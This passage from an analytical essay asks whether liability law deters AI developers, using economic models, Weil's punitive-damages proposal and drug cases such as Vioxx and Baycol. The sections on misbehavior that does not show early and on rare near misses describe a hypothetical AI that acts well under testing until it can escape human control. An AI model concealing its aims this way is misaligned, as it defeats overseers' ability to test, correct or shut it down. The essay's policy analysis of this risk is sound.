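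The same result holds under negligence law, because companies in the model take reasonable care and so owe no damages. Under strict liability the disclosure rule makes no difference, since customers who expect full compensation have no reason to care about test results. Polinsky and Shavell find that a duty to disclose can be better or worse overall than no duty, because customers who hear bad news can avoid the product. Their model leaves out harm to strangers. If an AI agent mostly endangers people other than its users, customers will pay little extra for proof of safety, and the company has less reason to test even when it can hide the result.

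Looking for problems also creates evidence. When a company monitors its employees, it deters some wrongdoing but makes the authorities more likely to learn of the rest. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, raised this problem for companies that are liable for their employees' crimes, and Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, developed it into a general account of corporate liability.

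Suppose that a company's staff commit ten frauds a year, that outsiders discover 20 percent of them, and that the company pays $1 million for each one discovered. It expects to pay $2 million a year. Monitoring would cut the frauds to five, but the company's own records would help outsiders discover 60 percent of those, so it would expect to pay $3 million. The company does better by not monitoring, although monitoring would prevent half the frauds. Raising the fine to $5 million per discovered fraud doesn't help, because the company would then expect to pay $10 million without monitoring and $15 million with it.

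Arlen and Kraakman distinguish monitoring, which makes wrongdoing easier to detect, from measures that only prevent it, such as tighter control over cash payments. Strict liability works well for prevention. An AI company could likewise reduce harm without creating evidence by restricting which accounts its agent can open. Detailed logs of the agent's actions would also help the company reduce harm, but victims' lawyers could obtain them through discovery. The threat of lawsuits therefore encourages the restrictions more reliably than the logs, although the company may need the logs to learn that the agent is misbehaving.

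### When liability does lead to warnings

Removing liability altogether would not necessarily make companies act sooner. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) considers a company that learns of a danger after selling its product. With no liability, the company does nothing, because customers have already paid and a warning would only add costs. If it must pay for the harm, it warns customers or buys the product back once the danger is serious enough. This result differs from Ben-Shahar's because harmed customers in this model sue whether or not the company discloses the danger. When victims already know what hurt them, a warning prevents future claims without prompting new ones.

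Even then, the company may do too little. In the summer of 2000, the retailer Williams-Sonoma learned that two customers had been unable to turn off the gas on a small propane grill. Nobody had been hurt. The company contacted nearly 1,000 buyers, offered them the $200 price plus a $50 gift certificate, and recovered all but two of the grills. *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (Spier, 2011) begins with this case but finds that a company under strict liability will usually offer too little money and will sometimes make no offer when it should.

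Suppose 1,000 people own a product that will do $150 of expected harm to each of them. The value they place on continuing to use it is spread evenly between $50 and $250. The 500 people who value it at less than $150 should stop using it, but they expect full compensation for any injury, so they have no reason to stop unless the company pays them. A higher offer would persuade more people, but the company would have to pay it to everyone who accepts. Its cheapest choice is to offer $100, which 250 people accept. This saves the company $12,500, while society gains $18,750, because many of the people who accept would have taken less. If contacting the owners cost $15,000, the company would not bother, even though the benefit to society would exceed that cost.

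A duty to warn customers after the sale would solve this problem in Spier's model. Under this duty, a company is liable for later injuries only if it failed to give a justified warning. Owners who are warned bear the risk themselves, so the right 500 people stop using the product. By 2009 more than 30 US states had adopted some version of this duty. But to apply it perfectly, a court would have to know how dangerous the product was, how much its users valued it and what it would have cost to reach them. Spier calls these "heroic assumptions." The cost of reaching users should matter less for AI companies, which can display a notice in the app or switch the system off.

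### Testing Ben-Shahar's assumptions

Ben-Shahar's evidence that recalls bring lawsuits consists mainly of two drug withdrawals, those of Vioxx and the cholesterol drug Baycol. His assumption that every harmed past customer will sue and win is extreme. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later safety measure, such as a recall, as proof that the product was defective, though victims can still learn from a recall what may have hurt them. If a recall led 90 percent of past customers to collect instead of all, the company with two past sales for every future sale would recall below $300 instead of $200.

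The argument is weakest where victims can already tell who harmed them. If π is 1, a recall reveals nothing new, and α drops out of the formula. Waymo had no unsuspecting past victims for a recall to alert, which may be one reason it could recall its software so readily in 2024, after two of its cars hit the same towed truck. A company whose bookkeeping agent has falsified invoices is in a worse position, because many of its customers may still think their accounts are correct.

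The model also assumes that a company can't withdraw a product without announcing the withdrawal. If a drug maker removed a popular medicine from pharmacies, people would probably ask why. But an AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can replace it overnight and describe the new version as an upgrade. Past victims learn nothing, so the company's liability for past harm stays at qπαH, and it withdraws the AI model whenever V < qπH. Secrecy removes the distortion that discourages stopping, but customers with falsified invoices get no warning, and other developers don't learn about the failure.

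The model also doesn't allow for leaks. If there is an even chance that the danger becomes public anyway, and everyone then sues as they would after a recall, the average chance that a victim collects without a recall rises from 80 to 90 percent. The table lists the earnings per sale below which the company would recall. In every case, a recall is worthwhile for society when earnings per sale are below $400.

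| Past sales per future sale (α) | Ben-Shahar's assumptions | Even chance of a leak | All damages doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 | $400 | $600 |
| 2 | $200 | $350 | $400 |
| 4 | $0 | $250 | $0 |

A 50% chance of a leak removes the distortion when α is 1 and most of it when α is 2. AI developers may find it hard to keep misbehavior secret, because many users and outside researchers can test the same model. Misbehavior in a system that the developer uses only in-house would be easier to hide.

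The last column is relevant to Ben-Shahar's conclusion that greater liability would slow recalls further. His formula supports this for damages a company owes only because it issued a recall, but not for damages in general. If courts doubled all damages, the company's threshold would also double, and the company would recall sooner as long as the threshold was above zero. Only a company with more than four past sales for every future sale would resist longer, because its threshold is already negative. High damages are therefore less harmful than Ben-Shahar suggests for a product new to the market, and least useful for one that has been on sale for a long time.

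### Penalties for hiding

Ben-Shahar's basic model has no penalty for concealment. *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* (Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang, 2020) includes one, and the carmakers in its model still hide some defects. The paper was written after Toyota and General Motors had paid large sums to settle criminal charges over defects they had hidden. Carmakers in the United States and Britain must report suspected defects to a regulator. The American regulator announces its investigations as they begin, while the British one says nothing publicly unless it finds a defect.

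In the model, a carmaker receives an imperfect sign of a defect and decides whether to report it. If it reports the sign, the regulator may investigate at once. If it hides the sign, customers' complaints may still trigger a later investigation, which may expose the cover-up. Cho and colleagues estimated the model's parameters from Toyota's unintended-acceleration defect, with an expected harm of $125 per car. A carmaker that hides the sign of a real defect has a 25 percent chance of being investigated later, and that investigation has a 20 percent chance of exposing the cover-up, so the chance of paying the penalty is only 5 percent. The penalty is roughly $150 per car sold, which makes the expected penalty about $7.50 per car, while a recall costs $250 per car.

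In the model, carmakers in both countries hide defects that probably exist but would do only moderate harm, because the regulator may never investigate them. American carmakers also hide some of the more harmful defects, since announcing an investigation reduces their sales even if the regulator finds nothing wrong. When the warning sign is fairly reliable, a British carmaker reports defects with an expected harm above $112 per car, while an American one reports only those above $152. The expected harm from Toyota's defect falls between these thresholds. In an extension of the model, a regulator that cares more about preventing harm investigates more readily, and carmakers respond by hiding more defects.

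The contrast between the countries depends partly on how buyers react. Cho and colleagues assume that buyers treat an announced defect as certain. If buyers instead allow for the chance of a false alarm, the defects that an American carmaker would hide have an expected harm of at most $165 per car, down from $227. Cho and colleagues also point out that most of the recent high-profile cover-ups came to light in the United States, but American investigators may be better at finding them.

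Punitive damages are the obvious reply to all of these models, because they depend on what the company knew. In Ben-Shahar's example, a company with two past sales for every future sale has a threshold that is $200 too low. Suppose a court has a 10 percent chance of learning what the company knew if the product is harmful and the company keeps selling it. Punitive damages of $4,000 per future sale would then close the gap (0.5 × 0.1 × $4,000 = $200). That is less than twice the $2,400 in ordinary damages the company would owe for a harmful product, and well within Florida's three-to-one limit on punitive damages, which is at issue in the Tesla appeal. The reply is therefore a good one if victims' lawyers can find the evidence reasonably often. If the chance were only 1 percent, punitive damages would have to be $40,000 per future sale, which few courts would allow.

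Ben-Shahar also questions whether courts could reliably establish what a company knew, when it knew it, and how serious the danger looked at the time. If courts make mistakes, a cautious company may recall safe products. And if companies expect punitive damages however early they recall, a recall becomes even more expensive and they wait longer. To prevent that delay, courts would have to treat a company that recalled promptly much better than one that waited, but a jury looking at an injured plaintiff may not distinguish a month's delay from a year's.

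Punitive damages also encourage testing less than they encourage recalls, because a developer that never ran a test can say it didn't know about the misbehavior. Courts can treat a failure to test as careless, and sometimes as reckless, but a plaintiff's lawyer would much rather have a bad test report than have to prove that the company should have run the test.

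## The case that the worst AI harms lie beyond liability

Punitive damages can't take more from a company than it has. A company with $50 billion would lose the same amount in a $100 billion disaster as in a $1 trillion one. Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it can't pay the damages it would owe, and damages above its assets add no deterrence. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard, analyzed the problem in 1986, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies his argument to startups with limited funds that sell AI legal help. Critics of the optimists' forecast think the problem matters most for the largest harms AI could cause.

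Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and its developer has $50 billion. A precaution that halves the chance is worth $5 billion to society but saves the developer only $250 million. A precaution that instead reduces the damage to $100 billion, with the chance unchanged, is worth $9 billion to society and nothing to the developer, which would lose all $50 billion in either disaster.

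Limited assets can also make precautions cheaper, a point that Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, credits to the economist Randolph Beard. If a company spends $10 million on safety and a ruinous accident still happens, its owners are no worse off for having spent the money, because it would otherwise have gone to the victims. With a 20 percent chance of ruin, the precaution therefore costs the owners $8 million on average. With a 1-in-1,000 chance, the discount is only $10,000, so the effect does little to prevent rare catastrophes.

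Trout asks whether AI companies could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that private insurers might cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors. These assessments rest on finances from 2025, which go out of date quickly in this industry. But the disasters that worry the critics would cost far more than $20 billion. At the $10 million per life that American regulators use, 2,000 deaths would reach that amount. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

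Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doubts that limited assets are the main problem. Trout doesn't expect the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Trout thinks the race for market share matters more, as does the fact that preventing rare disasters wins few customers. If Trout is right, liability is a weak deterrent even for companies that can pay.

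Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favors strict liability, points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody could sue after human extinction or any disaster that stopped the courts from working. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, he imagines a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The gamble is worth $50 billion to the company, leaving aside its owners' own lives. At $10 million a life, eight billion deaths would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of them is an expected loss of $80 billion. A company that cared only about profit would take the gamble even though the world should refuse it.

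### How companies with little to lose behave

The best evidence that limited assets change how firms behave comes from pollution and other environmental hazards. Trout calls this evidence strong and cites Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), who found that hazardous work had moved into small companies, where victims have less to collect.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, had a cleaner test. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Some federal appeals courts had previously given parents weaker protection, so the decision changed the law more in some parts of the country than in others. Akey and Appel found that where parents gained protection, their subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent relative to subsidiaries elsewhere.

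The subsidiaries showed no sign of producing more, so their pollution seems to have risen because they invested less in controlling it. Akey and Appel also found that the less solvent subsidiaries drove the increase. That fits the theory, because a subsidiary that can't pay for a cleanup has little reason to prevent pollution once its parent is shielded from liability. But the effect is modest, so most of the companies' efforts to limit pollution evidently had other causes, such as regulation.

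The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that each added layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions. This is only a correlation, and companies in dirtier businesses may have more layers for other reasons.

An AI developer could try the same thing by putting a risky agent in a subsidiary with few assets or licensing it to a small company. Either arrangement would protect the developer less if it had trained the model itself, because victims could still sue the developer for its own carelessness.

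When an AI company fails, its victims may collect very little. Suppose a chatbot company once valued at $1 billion goes bankrupt while families are suing it over deaths. Its only valuable remaining asset, its platform, sells for $30 million. However large their losses, the families would have to share that sum with the company's other creditors.

A buyer in a bankruptcy auction usually takes the business without its old debts, so a product can stay on the market after the company that owed the damages is gone. If the developer of a misaligned agent went bankrupt, its creditors would want to sell the model to someone who would use it.

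### Harm with no single culprit

Some large harms might involve no identifiable defendant. Trout thinks courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for many harms that arise when different companies' agents interact, because victims couldn't show which company's agent was responsible. If trading agents from a dozen developers triggered one another's sales and crashed a market, each developer could say that its own agent had reacted sensibly to the others.

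Competition between developers creates a similar gap. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts people. The victims could sue OpenAI but not Meta, even though Meta's decision added to the danger.

Weil still thinks liability is better suited to AI than to climate change, because a particular AI system usually harms particular people, whereas everyone's emissions contribute to a flood. That seems right for an agent that empties bank accounts, but much less so for the market crash.

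### Misbehavior that does not show early

The optimists' forecast depends on small problems appearing before large ones. Weil describes a system that understands its situation well enough to serve its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. It might behave well simply because developers retrain or shut down models that misbehave, which would prevent it from achieving its aims. Its test results would be clean and its customers satisfied. The company's estimate of h, the chance of serious harm, would stay near zero until the disaster, and even unlimited damages multiplied by that estimate would give the company little reason to stop.

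Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to develop like earlier technologies, reply that deception is an engineering problem. Developers already test for it and can keep doing so after release. Testers can examine a model's internals, which no one can do with a dishonest employee, and they can use AI to help detect deception. Companies can also reduce the damage from anything the tests miss by putting safeguards around the model, such as limits on what it can access.

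The strength of this reply depends on whether testing keeps up with the models. Developers have caught models deceiving people, which shows that testing can work, but nobody can infer from those cases how many others went undetected. A clean result is also ambiguous, because an honest model and one that waits until after testing to deceive would both produce it. The safeguards around the model are the stronger part of the reply, since they can work even if nobody has detected the deception. But they cost money and make agents less useful, and a company that sees no sign of danger has little reason to pay for them.

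### Weil's proposal

Weil accepts much of this case. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes that when a smaller accident reveals the risk of such a catastrophe, the company responsible should pay punitive damages for that risk, in addition to ordinary damages for the harm the accident caused.

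In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from the staff. One hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury decides that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is $2 billion in expected harm. Each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

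These damages cover the whole risk only if a near miss was certain to happen. If the near miss had only a 10 percent chance of happening, a company deciding whether to use the system would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To correct this, the court must divide the expected harm by the chance of a near miss. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss is $1 billion in expected harm, so the award must be $10 billion if a near miss had a 10 percent chance and $100 billion if it had a 1 percent chance.

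Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

Punitive award to one plaintiff = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate.
- CP is the plaintiff's own loss.
- CT is the total harm of the compensable kind that the company should have expected.
- EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If halving the one halves the other, EP is 1. If it cuts the other by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
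- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

Suppose EP equals EA, and there is a 10 percent chance of a near miss that would cost its victims $10 million. CT is then 10 percent of that, or $1 million. If the near miss happens, the victims' losses are ten times CT, so together they receive ten times N, or $10 billion.

However, Weil uses CT inconsistently. He defines it as expected harm but later treats it as the harm the system actually did. The second reading makes CT $10 million, so the victims would receive only $1 billion, and a company planning ahead would expect to pay a tenth of the harm it expected to cause. He says he wants companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, which requires the first reading.

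### Estimating the odds in court

A jury would have to choose a value for N after hearing experts for each side disagree. Weil suggests that jurors use safety tests to estimate, for each route to catastrophe, whether the system was capable of it and how likely it was to try. They would ask what a reasonable person should have thought when the company released the system. Weil doesn't think juries need to be precise, because companies respond to the award they expect and errors in both directions would cancel out.

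Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects estimates of the chance of catastrophe to be improvised and to vary widely, and warns that companies might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety. The award is proportional to the estimate, so if one expert puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the award in the earlier example is either $10 billion or $100 million.

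Errors in jury awards also don't cancel out if a company can't pay the highest awards. Suppose the right award is $10 billion and the company has $10 billion. If half of juries award nothing and the other half award $20 billion, the average award is correct, but the company pays only $5 billion on average.

Weil replies that a regulator must also estimate the risk, and without the evidence an accident would provide. That is a fair point, but a regulator often needs only a rougher estimate. A cheap precaution may be worth requiring whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

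American courts would have to change their rules substantially to adopt the proposal. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards that are a high multiple of the victim's loss. In the clinical trial, the ratio is 200 to 1. Under a three-to-one limit like Florida's, the patients would receive a total of $30 million in punitive damages instead of $2 billion. Weil told AXRP that people should not expect courts to follow his advice, and he thinks legislation is more likely to work. He was still recommending the proposal in July 2026.

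### If near misses are rare

Weil says that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms 1,000 times larger than the most a company can insure. If there are only ten, he doubts that punitive damages would deter the most extreme risks.

In the examples above, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent. If the chance of a near miss is 10 percent, we should expect 100 near misses for every catastrophe, and the award is $10 billion. If it is 1 percent, we should expect ten, and the award is $100 billion. Weil puts the largest insurance policies at around $10 billion, which would barely cover the first award and fall far short of the second. The proposal therefore avoids the judgment-proof problem only when near misses are much more common than catastrophes.

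Near misses would be rare if a system hid its aims until it could succeed. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, worried that the scheme would work mainly for systems dangerous enough to do harm but not capable enough to get away with it. Weil answered that some systems will have narrow or short-term goals and won't mind being caught, while others will attempt something larger and fail. He later cited a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which safeguards and containment failed in ways that would also matter in a catastrophe. Such warnings do happen, but the most capable systems may still give none. Weil concedes that if near misses are unlikely, governments may need to approve systems before release, as they do with drugs.

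Companies might also make near misses rare by training away the small, visible failures without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil's formula guards against this by raising the award as near misses become less likely, but this works only while the company can pay the award. Suppose a company has $20 billion. If it cuts the chance of a near miss from 10 percent to 5 percent, the award doubles to $20 billion, and the company still expects to pay $1 billion. If it cuts the chance to 1 percent, the award rises to $100 billion, but the company can pay only a fifth of that, so its expected payment falls to $200 million even though a catastrophe is as likely as before.

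### A reason to hide near misses

The proposal also increases the reward for concealment. A near miss might cost its victims $10 million and bring a $10 billion punitive award. Suppose the victims have a 30 percent chance of finding out what happened and winning if the company says nothing. Silence would then save the company an expected $7 million under ordinary damages, but about $7 billion under Weil's proposal. If courts raised the award further to make up for the near misses that never reach them, companies would gain even more by staying silent.

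Large awards would also make near misses harder to hide, because many lawyers would spend years investigating a case for a share of $20 million, while few would do it for a $100,000 injury. But a company that expected to lose might offer the victims a generous confidential settlement. It would then pay something for the risk it took, which is most of what Weil wants, but other developers using similar methods would not learn that the system had nearly caused a catastrophe.

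## How drug makers responded to early warnings

Large drug companies meet several of the conditions liability needs to work. They can pay big awards, patients usually know which pills they took, and regulators make companies collect reports of suspected side effects. If exposure to lawsuits makes companies stop when their own data look bad, the drug industry is a good place to look for examples.

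### Vioxx

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx, Merck's brand of the painkiller rofecoxib, in May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding, and Merck wanted to show that Vioxx was gentler. Its VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with naproxen in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. By March 2000 Merck knew that patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems as those on naproxen, but more heart attacks. The full count was 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and four on naproxen, with about 4,000 patients in each group.

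No one in the trial took a placebo, so the result could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. Merck publicly favored the second explanation. But naproxen could explain the whole difference only if it prevented four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. In a March 2000 e-mail later disclosed in litigation, Merck's head of research wrote that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there."

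Merck disclosed the difference in heart attacks when it published the trial in November 2000, although the article counted only 17 of the 20. Merck said the other three had happened after the trial's cutoff date for heart problems. The FDA had the full figures, and an advisory panel discussed them in public in February 2001. By that August, cardiologists had warned of the risk in a leading medical journal. Merck added the VIGOR results to the drug's label in April 2002, and Vioxx continued to sell at about $2.5 billion a year.

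A trial called APPROVe settled the question. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) describes the trial, which enrolled 2,587 people with a history of growths in the large bowel to test whether taking Vioxx for three years would stop the growths from coming back. This time the comparison group took a placebo. By September 2004, 46 people on Vioxx had suffered a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck ended the trial early and withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30, within about a week of learning the result.

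Merck's own data had also shown signs of Vioxx's cardiovascular risk for some time. Joseph Ross, a physician at Mount Sinai School of Medicine, and his colleagues later pooled all 30 of the company's placebo-controlled trials of the drug, with about 20,000 participants. The data had become available through litigation, according to Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx*. The team combined the trials up to each date to find what an analyst would have seen at the time. It counted deaths from any cause together with heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events.

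| Data available by | Risk on Vioxx relative to placebo | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 |

A value of 1 means no extra risk. The December 2000 data were worrying but too limited to rule out chance. The June 2001 result was borderline. By April 2002, when the label changed, chance was an unlikely explanation, and Merck sold Vioxx for almost two and a half more years.

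Merck rejects this analysis. Its spokesman told MDedge, a medical news site, that the methods were flawed and the conclusions wrong, and all of the study's authors had worked as consultants for people suing the company. Merck's chief executive had testified to the Senate in November 2004 that, until APPROVe, the combined trials showed no difference from placebo in confirmed heart events, according to Medical Xpress (2009). Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Merck counted only events that reviewers had confirmed, which removes false alarms but leaves fewer cases and makes a real difference harder to see. Ross's team counted everything the trial doctors had reported. The team also chose its method after everyone knew the answer. The table shows fairly well that by mid-2001 Merck had reason to test the heart risk directly and quickly, but it doesn't show that Merck knew the drug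 was dangerous.

Merck has a decent case that it responded responsibly to the early warnings about Vioxx. It paid for APPROVe, the trial that confirmed the heart risk, let it run, and withdrew a best-selling drug without an order from the FDA. It had also planned to combine the heart data from APPROVe with data from two other long trials. But Merck ran APPROVe to find a new use for Vioxx. A trial designed to study heart attacks and begun soon after VIGOR might have confirmed the risk a couple of years earlier.

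### What Vioxx cost Merck

Some patients had sued over Vioxx before the withdrawal, and thousands more did so afterward. Merck's shares fell by about 27 percent on the day it announced the withdrawal. In November 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims, but the deal would take effect only if at least 85 percent of the plaintiffs accepted it (McClellan, *The Vioxx Litigation*). Analysts had earlier predicted that the claims would cost Merck $10 billion to $25 billion (Vanderbilt Law School, *“Mass Torts in a World of Settlement” author Richard Nagareda comments*).

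Merck sold roughly $8 billion of Vioxx between June 2001 and the drug's withdrawal. The settlement was smaller, and part of it went to people hurt before June 2001. Sales aren't profit, and Merck also spent more than $1 billion on its legal defense. Even so, if someone at Merck had foreseen all these costs in 2001, they could not have shown that damages alone made it cheaper to stop selling the drug.

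The bill stayed manageable partly because heart attacks are common. In the APPROVe trial, serious clotting events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients a year on Vioxx and 0.78 on the placebo. The drug caused about 48 percent of the events in the people taking it, and the rest would have happened anyway. A patient could prove that she took Vioxx and had a heart attack, but no test could show whether the drug had caused it. American civil courts ask whether the product more likely than not caused the injury, and some interpret this as requiring that it at least double the risk. Texas's supreme court overturned a Vioxx verdict in 2011 because the plaintiffs lacked evidence of a doubled risk. Applied strictly, this rule makes a company liable for all of its users' heart attacks if the drug causes 51 percent of them, but for none if it causes 48 percent.

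AI harms could have the same problem. If an AI system that screens loan applications increases wrongful refusals by 90 percent, most of the people it wrongly refuses would have been wrongly refused without it.

Juries also had trouble judging what Merck had known. In New Jersey, punitive damages required proof that Merck had deliberately withheld information from the FDA, and one jury awarded them even though a former FDA employee testified that the agency had been satisfied with what it received. *Rein in the Monster*, a New York Sun opinion column, describes the jury as guessing at questions the agency had already answered. The column is partisan, but the difficulty it describes is the one Ben-Shahar raised about basing damages on a company's knowledge.

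In November 2011 Merck agreed to pay $950 million and plead guilty to a misdemeanor for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. The plea is poor evidence that Merck hid the drug's heart risk, because it covered only the promotion. The civil part of the agreement also settled claims that Merck had misled people about heart safety, but the company did not admit to them.

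### Baycol

Bayer's conduct over Baycol is harder to defend. Baycol, sold in some countries as Lipobay, was a statin, a type of drug that lowers cholesterol. In *Market withdrawal of Baycol (cerivastatin)* (2001), Bayer reminded doctors that all statins can occasionally cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can destroy the kidneys and kill. Baycol caused it far more often than other statins did.

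In *Potential for Conflict of Interest*, Psaty, Furberg and colleagues used documents from a Texas trial to reconstruct what Bayer knew. Bayer launched Baycol in the United States in February 1998. About 100 days later, it had reports of six American patients with muscle breakdown or strong signs of it. Five of them were also taking gemfibrozil, another cholesterol drug, though only about 1.5 percent of Baycol users took both. If the combination did not affect the risk, the chance that five of the six patients would be taking gemfibrozil was about 1 in 220 million.

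A three-day experiment could have tested whether Baycol and gemfibrozil interacted. In 1998 Baycol's label advised doctors to generally avoid combining any statin with drugs of gemfibrozil's type. In May 1999 Bayer added a specific warning against combining Baycol with gemfibrozil unless the benefit was likely to outweigh the risk. It did not rule out the combination completely until December 1999, more than 18 months after the first reports. Bayer's own study of the interaction, which it finished by April 2001 but never published, found that gemfibrozil raised the amount of Baycol in the body two to seven times.

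The December warning seems to have had little effect. Gemfibrozil users made up 63 percent of confirmed cases in the months before it and 62 percent in the months after.

Baycol was also dangerous on its own. In July 1999 a trial of a very high dose produced severe signs of muscle damage in about 12 percent of patients, and a company committee decided not to publish the results. In an internal analysis that December, the rate of muscle breakdown was ten times that of other statins, even among patients not taking gemfibrozil. In March 2000 company scientists wrote that Baycol "substantially elevates risk." Psaty and colleagues found no sign in the public documents that Bayer gave this analysis to regulators, doctors or patients.

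Meanwhile Bayer was expanding the use of its statin, Baycol. In July 2000 the FDA approved a daily dose of 0.8 milligrams, twice the previous maximum. That fall Bayer underbid its competitors to supply statins to patients in Cook County, Illinois, according to Public Citizen's *Op-Ed in Pharmacoepidemiology and Drug Safety on Drug Safety Withdrawals*. Bayer withdrew Baycol in August 2001. FDA scientists later calculated that doctors had reported 36 times as many deaths from muscle breakdown per prescription for Baycol as for the other statins combined. Five other statins were on the market, so patients would have lost very little if Bayer had withdrawn Baycol a year earlier.

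Psaty and colleagues had all been paid experts for patients suing Bayer, though they wrote the article without pay and used only public documents. Exhibits that lawyers pick for a trial are also bound to be one-sided. Bayer said in Pharmafile's *Bayer denies Lipobay cover-up* (2003) that the leaked evidence had been taken out of context and that the company had acted "responsibly, promptly and appropriately." The Texas jury, which heard both sides, found for Bayer. Still, Bayer has offered no context that explains why doctors could not see the internal comparison with other statins.

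### The lawsuits that followed Baycol

Ben-Shahar uses Baycol to show that a recall opens the floodgates. He writes that Bayer recalled it less than two years after launch, that nobody had sued before then, and that close to 15,000 lawsuits followed within a year. The dates are wrong. Baycol was on the American market for three and a half years, and the lawsuits built up more slowly:

- In August 2002, a year after the withdrawal, Bayer faced just over 2,000 lawsuits, according to IndustryWeek's *Bayer Faces Over 2,000 Lawsuits In Wake Of Lipobay Scandal* (2002). Some were class actions on behalf of many people.
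- The number of plaintiffs rose from 5,700 in November 2002 to 7,400 in January 2003, according to Deutsche Welle's *Baycol Lawsuits Increase at Bayer* (2003).
- In January 2004 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota heard that 9,943 cases were active.
- By May 2005 the total had reached 14,700, according to PharmaTimes' *Bayer sees $1.1bn in Baycol payouts* (2005).

The number of lawsuits against Bayer did reach the figure Ben-Shahar gives, but it took nearly four years. By then, only about one case in five had led to a payment, whereas in Ben-Shahar's model every past victim collects. Bayer had paid $1.13 billion to settle almost 3,000 cases, or about $380,000 each. Roughly 5,700 others had been dropped or dismissed. About 6,000 were still pending, but Bayer knew of fewer than 50 cases in the United States that it thought might be worth settling.

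Insurance further reduced the cost to Bayer. The company had $1.2 billion of coverage and set aside another €347 million of its own in 2003 and 2004. Investors had feared much worse, with Deutsche Welle reporting estimates of up to $10 billion at the height of the panic. For both Vioxx and Baycol, outsiders' estimates were at least double what the company ended up paying in settlements, which suggests that the fear of liability can exceed the actual liability. But the fear arose after the companies had withdrawn the drugs, too late to affect their decisions.

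It is also unclear whether fear of lawsuits held Bayer back. Baycol users faced a risk 36 times higher than normal, which means the drug caused about 97 percent of the fatal cases among them, and a doctor who saw such a case could easily suspect it. Victims would therefore have learned less from a recall than Vioxx victims did. Hope of future sales may be enough to explain the delay, since Baycol had been one of Bayer's most promising products.

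Some evidence suggests that Bayer avoided looking for bad news about a drug, though it was worried about regulators rather than victims. GMWatch (2006), a campaign group, reproduced a commentary quoting a memo in which a company executive opposed a study of the drug's risks. The executive reasoned that the company would have to give the FDA any bad news it had, but "if we don't have it, we can't give it to them."

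Even after paying claims over its drug Baycol, Bayer failed in 2006 to tell the FDA about a study suggesting that Trasylol, a drug that limits bleeding in heart surgery, could cause serious harm. FDAnews' *Bayer Suspends Two Over Failure to Share Data With FDA* reports that the company suspended two employees and blamed a "serious error in judgment." Bionity's *Bayer Reports Findings of Trasylol Independent Investigation* reports that a later inquiry for the company found human error and no intent to conceal. If that is right, the information never reached the people responsible for passing it on, and larger damages might not have helped much.

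### Avandia

Avandia, a diabetes drug from the British company GSK, went on sale in 1999. Staff of the US Senate Finance Committee reported in February 2010 that GSK had known of a possible heart risk years before the public did, and that its executives had tried to intimidate doctors who raised the subject. One of the doctors was John Buse, a diabetes specialist in North Carolina who had voiced concerns in 1999. GSK rejected the report and said it had studied the drug's safety extensively and shared its findings with regulators.

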